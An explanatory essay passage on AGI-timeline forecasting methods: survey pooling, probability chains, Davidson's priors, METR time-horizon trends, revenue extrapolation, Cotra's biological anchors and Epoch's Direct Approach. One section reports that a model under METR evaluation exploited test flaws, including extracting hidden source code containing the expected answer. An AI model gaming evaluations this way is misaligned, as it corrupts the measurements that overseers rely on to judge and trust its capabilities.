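A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so the three answers become 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. The rule multiplies these odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

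(1/99 × 1/9 × 3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.119, and 0.119/1.119 ≈ 11%

The median, or middle answer, is 10%, so the same three opinions can be reported as either 24% or 10%.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme answers than the mean. If the first person says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean only falls from 23.7% to 23.4%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 11% to 5%. The larger drop is reasonable if the person has strong evidence for such a low number, but the mean is safer if they are just overconfident. If one person says 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the others say. Many respondents to the 2023 survey did answer 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not use this rule without first replacing those answers with less extreme values that he chose himself.

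Averaging the years instead of the probabilities lets a few very large answers pull the mean far above the median, because an answer can't be less than zero years but has no upper limit. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

The survey's organisers average the probabilities for each year, which gave 2047 and 2116. Adamczewski used the median instead and combined the answers about tasks and occupations, weighted equally, into a single forecast. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better rule. His reason for combining the two questions is more persuasive. Of the seven papers he found that cited either date from the survey, six gave only the earlier one.

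A pooled probability may also match almost nobody's opinion. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the individual probabilities cluster near zero and near 100%. Many of the researchers are nearly certain but disagree about whether it will happen by then, and a reader who sees only the average might think that thousands of them are in doubt.

### Selecting and rewarding forecasters

AI Impacts chooses participants who have published research and pays them for taking part, regardless of their answers. Other organisers choose participants for their forecasting skill or try to reward accuracy.

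Metaculus doesn't select its forecasters at all. Anyone can register, and the pooled forecast gives recent predictions more weight. It scores users when a question comes due, and the reward is mostly a public reputation, with prize money in some tournaments. The scoring uses logarithms, which make honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster states the probability p and scores ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Someone who really believes the chance is q then expects a score of

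q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p = q. This works well for next month's election. On a question about AGI, a careless forecaster may not lose any points for ten years, and may have left the site by then.

Samotsvety, the small team in Epoch AI's review, recruits by invitation from people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Its members have a group reputation to protect. They can also question one another's reasoning before combining their forecasts, although the forecasts are then no longer independent.

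The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as people with strong forecasting records. Panelists answer new questions every month, and the questions about the near future give them a record that others can check. A later section looks at how accurate such panels have been.

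For questions that no official statistic will settle, the Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks panelists to predict the panel's own later opinion. The organisers can then resolve the question by polling the panel, but the forecast is a predicted share of panelists rather than the probability of an outcome. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to its report on one such question. The report first presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge, by 2030, that AI most closely matches that scenario. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of their colleagues to see it as rapid.

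### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

Some forecasters break the question into steps, which makes an elicited forecast look much more like a model. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders list ten things that must all happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then

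P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

The first two steps, both in software, are inventing the necessary algorithms (60%) and finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans (40%), for a combined 24%. The next three are running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%), for a combined 4.4%. The last five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delays that AI itself causes (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%), for a combined 38%. Multiplying 24%, 4.4% and 38% gives 0.4%.

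The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and would hold for any ten events, whether or not they involved AI. It is therefore not an explanatory model by the criteria of the previous section. If a government halves the growth of chip production, the equation doesn't show how far the 46% should fall, or whether costlier chips should also lower the 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support some of their numbers with calculations, such as estimates of future computing costs, and those calculations may represent causes. But the multiplication that produces the final probability only combines ten probabilities estimated by judgment.

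The final probability is also very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the steps. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Raising each step by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%, makes the event about 18 times as likely. In the AI Impacts survey, a change of wording alone moved the median probability at 20 years by the same amount, from 30% to 50%.

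Critics argue that such chains systematically come out too low, an error that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. The main reason is that people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose AI progress in the coming decades will be either easy or hard, with equal chances. In the easy case each of ten steps has a 90% chance, and in the hard case each has 10%. Considered alone, every step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.1%. The correct answer is

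0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%

because the early successes are strong evidence that progress is easy. The conditional probabilities should rise from 50% for the first step to 82% for the second and 89% for the third, and then stay near 90%. A forecaster who lets them rise too little will get a total that is far too low.

People are also reluctant to give a step a probability as high as 98%, so a longer list tends to produce a lower overall probability even when the extra steps add no real obstacle. If a forecaster splits an 80% step into two equal halves, each half should get about 89%, but a forecaster who gives both 80% gets 64% overall. The list may also leave out alternatives. For instance, better software might make up for a shortage of chips, so expanding chip production might not be strictly necessary.

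Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can reply that their estimates are already conditional on the earlier steps, so a critic has to say which numbers are too low and why. They thought a total above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. Their target is also demanding, since it requires AI that is cheap and widely available as well as capable. Somebody who guesses the whole probability at once can easily overlook requirements such as robots or power stations, and so overestimate the probability.

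The reply is right that naming a fallacy doesn't refute the 0.4% estimate. But the geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 58%, and a mean of 79% would raise their product to 10%. The dispute is over whether a typical step deserves a little under 60% or a little under 80%, and people can't judge events of this kind that finely. The list helps two forecasters find where they disagree, since they can compare their numbers step by step, but it is weak evidence that the probability is 0.4% rather than 5%.

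### What written reasons add

A forecaster who gives only a number may still have a causal account behind it. Suppose two people give a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. One reasons that chip factories can probably supply the effective compute that AGI needs, while the other expects existing AI systems to find better algorithms using chips that companies already own. A cut in chip supply should then lower the first forecast much more than the second.

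*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) aims to learn both what people believe about AI and why. The reasons forecasters give can partly serve as a model. A reader can check whether the claim about chip factories is true, and an analyst can turn it into an equation, ask the forecaster for the missing numbers and compare the resulting date with the stated one. A later section describes the results when analysts ran forecasters' own inputs through a model.

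Written reasons can also mislead. A person may settle on 30% by instinct and look for arguments afterwards, in which case new facts about chips would not change the number. An organiser can test for this by asking beforehand how far the forecast would move in a chip shortage and, if a shortage occurs, checking whether it moves that far. Pooling forecasts makes the reasons harder to recover. The average of the two forecasts above is 30%, but a reader cannot tell from it that only one of the forecasters expects chips to decide the date.

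## Base rates and trend lines

Extrapolations need fewer assumptions than explanatory models, but they depend on one or two decisive numbers chosen by judgment. Some start from a base rate, which is how often comparable efforts succeed. Others extend a trend line, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### A chance of success from a record of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should have assigned in 2021 to AGI being built by 2036. In the simplest version of his answer, each year of research is a trial that either produces AGI or fails, and the chance of success is unknown but the same every year.

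The mathematician Laplace proposed that if the sun has risen on each of N days and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. Nobody built AGI in any of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, so by the same rule the chance that someone builds it in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

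Davidson rejects this figure because the two imaginary observations imply a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. With one-month trials, the chance of success within ten years is 99%.

His repair keeps one imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. Let p be the chance of success on the first trial. One success in 1/p imaginary observations gives the right starting chance, and n real failures raise the total to n + 1/p:

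chance of success on the next trial = 1/(n + 1/p)

The same result follows from Bayesian statistics. The imaginary observations correspond to a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 and 1/p − 1. Each failure adds 1 to the second parameter, so the mean after n failures is 1/(n + 1/p). Laplace's rule is the special case p = 1/2.

With p = 1/300, the chance of success in the first year after 2020 is 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364. The chance of failing 16 times in a row is

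363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If one continues the calculation, the probability of AGI reaches 50% only after 363 more years, in 2383.

### What Davidson had to judge

Once an analyst has chosen a starting year and a unit of effort, they can count the failures from the historical record. The most important remaining choice is p, and the rest is arithmetic. Davidson favours values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give probabilities of 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036.

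Davidson bases this range on four comparisons. In his list of 11 ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build and succeeded in building, the median time taken was 75 years, but the list leaves out failures. He puts p below 1/130 based on how rarely technologies have transformed work and society. He also caps p at about 1/100, because applying a higher value to every ambitious technology now under development would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about one in 170 solved per year, but he considers them the least similar to AGI. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak".

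Choosing p comes close to choosing a timeline. A p of 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years, so anyone who picks it has already chosen a median timeline as of 1956.

The starting year matters less because, with p = 1/300, the 300 in the denominator is larger than most plausible counts of failures. With the same p, starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought in symbols, lowers it to 2.3%.

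The unit of effort has a larger effect. Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the compute used for the largest systems. His central estimate then rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with compute, because he expected both to grow quickly enough for many trials to occur before 2036. He weighted the versions by intuition and arrived at 8% overall, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

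Readers can use the compute version to answer one "what if" question. If compute grows more slowly, fewer trials happen before 2036 and the probability falls. But the calculation only assigns each increase in compute a chance of success. It doesn't model how more computation would make a system more capable.

Davidson leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI because he wants a prior that other evidence can then change. His simplest formula lowers the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 in 2020 to 1/370 in 2026, and it would have done the same if AI had not improved at all in those years. The framework is more useful for testing the argument that decades of failure make AGI unlikely soon. Sixty-four years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1/300 by less than a fifth, so according to Davidson, someone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected from the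 start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Measuring a time horizon

Trend lines use the evidence of progress that Davidson excludes. The best-known one comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software and AI research, ranging from questions that take a professional a few seconds to projects that take more than eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had each AI system try every task about eight times, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

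chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. A system with a horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86 succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is thus five times shorter than at 50%, which is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found a difference of four to six times. The hours measure how long a person needs, and the AI system may finish much faster.

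They then plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An analyst who extrapolates has to decide which period the future will resemble. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes one such decision. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and its author raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real. Within weeks, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus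 4.6, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

### From sixteen hours to a working month

The usual target is 167 hours, one month of full-time work. If D is the doubling time in months, the wait for a horizon H is

wait = D × log₂(H/h)

Suppose h is now 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours would then take about 3.4 doublings, since 167/16 is about 10.4. The table gives the wait for this target and for two longer ones, at each of three doubling times.

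| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 30 months | 41 months | 72 months |

The data don't determine which row means AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees often begin to produce value after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a job as a person does. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for any task would beat humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo's definition covers all kinds of work, whereas METR tested software and research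 tasks, and Kwa and colleagues say they are not forecasting "1-month AGI". They add that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

Many readers overlooked this gap. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, people took the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, though it contained little about AGI except evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

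The answer also depends on whose working month one uses. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Measured in maintainers' time, the horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter, and a month-long horizon would arrive 9 to 17 months later if the horizon doubles every four months.

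Real work can also be harder than test tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. Reaching a one-month horizon would take 5.8 more doublings, or 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Success rates were still rising fast, from 23% and 13% in March. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If so, an analyst who corrects the starting point but not the growth rate will still get too early a date.

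### How the measurement weakened in 2026

To locate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By early 2026 it was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and for 26 of those 31 METR had estimated the human time, not measured it. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, a month-long horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 20 months away.

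Cheating made matters worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three incompatible values from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Wait for 167 hours at a 4-month doubling |
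|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 16 months |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

METR considers none of the three robust. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so it was interpreting the measurement partly by the trend line that the measurement should have tested.

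Other checks suggest that the slope of the line is more reliable than its height. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift would move a projected date by about five months. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

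Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a problem with the slope of the trend. He replaced METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time with a more flexible curve. On this curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading systems crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may reflect how little difficulty rises across it.

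In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues for discarding the benchmark because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. He concludes that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong for the slope, which has held up under several changes of method, but his objections are a good reason to be cautious about reading "a month" off the chart.

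*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published in November, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks can make it possible to measure the most capable models again, but they can't show when AI will be able to do work that no automatic test can score.

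### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue avoids some of these problems because customers decide whether the work was worth paying for. The arithmetic is the same. Suppose AI companies together earn $100 billion a year, revenue triples annually, and an analyst decides that AGI would earn $10 trillion a year. Revenue has to grow a hundredfold, which takes log(100)/log(3) = 4.2 years. If revenue only doubles each year, that takes 6.6 years.

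The $10 trillion figure is as much a judgment as the working month, and revenue is a less direct sign of capability. Revenue can grow because more firms adopt existing systems, and it can stall because competition cuts prices while the systems improve. A company that kept its best system for its own research might reach AGI without any sales from it. The trend must also end eventually, because two more years of tripling would take revenue from $10 trillion to $90 trillion, most of the world economy's present output.

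### The six questions applied

| Question | Semi-informative prior, yearly trials | Time-horizon trend | Revenue trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables that one can define without the date? | Years of research; p is nearly a date itself | Horizon and release date; the AGI threshold only with independent grounds | Revenue; the threshold only with independent grounds |
| A new date when a cause changes? | No | No | No |
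| Source of the numbers | Judgment for p, start and unit; a count of failures | Measurement and estimates for task times, fitting for the slope, judgment for the threshold | Accounts, fitting for growth, judgment for the threshold |
| Results that the structure rules out | A yearly chance that rises over time | A lasting change of pace | A lasting change of pace |
| Predictions before arrival | None, except continued failure | Horizons of the next models | Next year's revenue |
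| Data for a test | Other research projects, for the general approach | Later models or withheld years | Later accounts or withheld years |

The best argument for trend lines is that their builders can adjust little. A straight line has two fitted numbers, so an analyst who wants an earlier date can change only the period, the starting value or the threshold, and readers can see each choice. A simple equation can also predict better than a correct one with many uncertain parameters, as Shmueli's error formula showed. The horizon trend covered a more than 3,000-fold increase between GPT-2 and o3 without anyone having to forecast chip prices, spending or new algorithms. Exponential growth also limits how far a measurement error shifts the forecast date. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would delay the date by 13 months, assuming a four-month doubling time.

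The same simplicity prevents these methods from accounting for changes in the causes of progress. Kwa and colleagues expected that training AI systems to act as agents, and later automating AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on compute growth could slow it. Their trend line includes none of these factors, so they could not calculate their effects. They attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between tests and real work.

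One such change may explain METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic has become about twice as fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The line through the company's test scores steepened around October 2025. An analyst can fit a new line to the later scores but can't tell from its slope whether progress will keep accelerating as the AI improves or slow down when some other input runs short.

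## Models of the computing power AGI would need

Models based on computing power show how AI progress would respond to a shortage of chips, which a trend line doesn't. But they depend on how many operations it takes to train AGI, a number that nobody has measured. This number was R in the simple equation of analysis B, and the analyst set it by judgment. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it from biology. In 2023 Epoch AI tried to estimate it from the errors that language models make when they predict text.

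### The biological anchors

Cotra's report forecasts the year when an AI project could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together count as transformative AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022) explains, she estimated how many operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then forecast when a developer could pay for them. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used it to make several estimates of the computation required, each called a "biological anchor".

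The *lifetime anchor* is the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Cotra thought this requirement was far too low, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and because a requirement that low would have implied that AlphaStar, an existing game-playing system, had a good chance of being transformative. Her median for this anchor is 10²⁸ operations.

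The *evolution anchor* is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median estimate is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The *neural network anchors* start from the brain's speed. A "subjective second" is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about as many operations per subjective second as a brain, and that it would have as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as is typical of neural networks that size. Then

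training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

The length of training depends on how many examples the model needs and how long each one is. Cotra estimated the number of examples from experiments with language models, in which the data required grew as N^0.8 for a model with N parameters. A model with 100 times the parameters needs about 40 times the data. The length of an example is the *effective horizon*, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks that a finished system can do. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a subjective second, whereas one that learns to run research projects might wait months. Cotra considered the effective horizon her largest source of uncertainty and divided the possibilities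 into short, medium and long.

The *genome anchor* keeps the brain's speed and a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Central requirement, in operations | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
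| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| All the anchors are much too low | None given | 10% | 100% |

Each anchor has a wide distribution around its central value. According to Epoch AI, the distributions together range from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

### The weights are elicited probabilities

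To combine the six anchors, let wᵢ be the weight on anchor i, Pᵢ(c) the probability under that anchor that c operations are enough, and C(t) the effective compute that a developer can afford in year t. The probability that training is affordable by year t is then

F(t) = w₁P₁(C(t)) + w₂P₂(C(t)) + … + w₆P₆(C(t))

The weights, including 5% for the lifetime anchor and 30% for medium horizons, are Cotra's own degrees of belief, not experimental results. AI Impacts pools its respondents' forecasts with the same kind of average, but Cotra averaged over hypotheses instead of people. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well", and she had worked with the organisation Ought to let readers see other people's forecasts for the parameters.

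*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, an early review by David Roodman, mainly criticizes this "ecumenical" approach. A weighted average suits rival hypotheses of which at most one is right. If the anchors were independent measurements of one quantity, the usual Bayesian rule would give the precise ones more weight and produce a narrower distribution. But a count of worm neurons hardly measures the computing power AGI would need, so a narrow distribution would have implied too much certainty.

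The running total in the table passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, which roughly explains the median. If Cotra had moved the whole 20% on long horizons to short ones, the total would have reached 50% at 10³³ operations, a thirtieth as many. With effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, about the rate she assumed after 2025, the median would be less than four years earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, similarly reports that the estimates barely change if one keeps only a brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days.

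### From operations to years

The rest of the model forecasts how much effective compute a developer can afford. The table shows where Cotra got the main inputs for both halves.

| Input | Cotra's value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Brain operations per second | Estimates from neuroscience | Borrowed, then adjusted by judgment |
| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% each | Judged |
| Effective horizon | 1 second to 32 years | Judged |
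| Growth of data with model size | N^0.8 | Fitted |
| Operations per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | Estimated from hardware, almost ten times too low |
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold gain | Fitted; limit judged |
| Operations needed as algorithms improve | Halve every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit | Fitted, then slowed by judgment |
| Spending on the largest training run | Fast growth to 2025, then doubles every 2 years up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Judged, with past megaprojects as a guide |

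Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The price of computing has halved twice since 2020, so each dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations and the whole run gets 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, that equals 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with the methods of 2020. From then on, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5) ≈ 2.5

The short-horizon anchor requires 10³² operations, about 60,000 times as many, so a developer can afford it after 12 years, in 2037. The higher anchors take longer to become affordable than this formula implies because spending reaches its limit.

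Cotra's full calculation gives an 8% chance that training a transformative model will be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. A developer would still have to build the model. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the early probabilities were somewhat too high, because of obstacles such as regulation, and the late ones too low, because researchers would find other routes to transformative AI.

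Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress shows how judgment can override a measurement. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from different years until each matched a well-known system from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times fewer operations, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because many researchers compete directly on such tests, whereas nobody can yet train a transformative model and check whether it now needs fewer operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her admission that there was "massive room for judgment" in this estimate, and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. In the example above, using a halving time of 16 months throughout would move the date for the short-horizon anchor from 2037 to 2033.

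### Cotra's change from 2050 to 2040

In 2020 the model's probabilities were close to Cotra's all-things-considered forecast. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that she moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which is about a threefold increase in the odds.

Part of this change came from new evidence. Cotra had underestimated how many operations a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten, which equals about two and a half years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Larger models had continued to improve, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, though she didn't know how much weight to give this. However, researchers at DeepMind showed that training data should grow in proportion to N, not N^0.8, so a model the size of a brain would need more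 training than she had assumed.

Cotra listed her reasons for the ten-year change roughly in order of importance, and the first was a new target. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also decided that such a model wouldn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made short horizons more plausible. She didn't base this on new experiments, and had seen little evidence that AI could learn long tasks with less computing power than she had thought. A good part of the ten-year change therefore came from redefining the target and giving more weight to short horizons.

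Cotra noticed pressure to keep her revision small, because a large one might make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, and pressure to shorten her timeline, because most people around her already expected AI soon. *AI Timelines* (2023) gives her subsequent median forecast for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs as 13 years, or about 2036. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo gave four years and Epoch AI's Ege Erdil gave forty, although all three had spent hundreds of hours on the question.

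### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach replaces the brain with a measured property of language models. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the construction. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models with different amounts of computation and data, and fitted an equation known as the Chinchilla scaling law. In outline:

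loss = unpredictability of the text + a term that shrinks with model size + a term that shrinks with data

The last two terms are the *excess loss*, the part that a better model could remove. They also determine how easily a judge can tell the model's text from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how each of them writes, starts undecided and updates by Bayes' rule. When the judge reads the person's text, the excess loss is the average evidence gained from each token. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so

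tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / excess loss

At an excess loss of 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens, less than a page.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge because they can't weigh all the evidence at once. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the ideal judge's total by a *human slowdown factor*. If people can consider only a tenth of the available text at a time, the factor is 10 and the 220 tokens become 2,200. Epoch AI assumes that a model does science as well as a human scientist if a human judge would have to read more text than a typical scientific paper contains to identify it as an AI. It also assumes that AI able to automate science is transformative.

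For a paper of 10,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 10, the excess loss has to fall to 2.2 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.0022. The scaling law converts that loss into a number of operations. Suppose the excess loss halves whenever training compute rises a hundredfold. Going from 0.01 to 0.0022 then takes about 23,000 times the compute. Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, and doubling it to 20 raises the target to 0.0044 and cuts the required increase in compute a hundredfold, to about 230 times.

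Epoch AI turned its estimates of the slowdown factor and the threshold into a distribution of required operations. It then lowered the probability of the smallest requirements, because training runs of up to about 10²⁵ operations had not produced transformative AI. Combining this distribution with forecasts of algorithms, spending and hardware, it estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

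Only the scaling law rests on controlled experiments. The researchers changed the inputs to training and recorded the loss, which comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. But the forecast extends the law far beyond the tested range, and from internet text to scientific papers. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in DeepMind's published data, and correcting for them gives earlier dates. The formula for an ideal judge is a mathematical result, but it assumes that the statistics of language stay constant throughout a text. Epoch AI described an experiment that could measure the slowdown factor but used estimates of it in the forecast. For the rate of algorithmic progress, it started from data on image recognition and adjusted them by judgment.

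The step from indistinguishable text to scientific ability is the weakest. Convergence Analysis describes the result as an upper bound on the computation needed, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists. The upper-bound argument works best with an ideal judge. A human reader may be unable to tell a sound paper from one with invented results, so a model could pass this test without being able to make discoveries. A larger slowdown factor, meaning a slower judge, brings the forecast date forward even though passing the test then shows less about competence.

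### Whether the brain explains anything

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain's computation does not cause AGI to arrive, so the biological anchors explain nothing. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews this objection and Yudkowsky's further claim that unpredictable new methods matter more than steady gains from better algorithms. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come sooner than Cotra's model implied.

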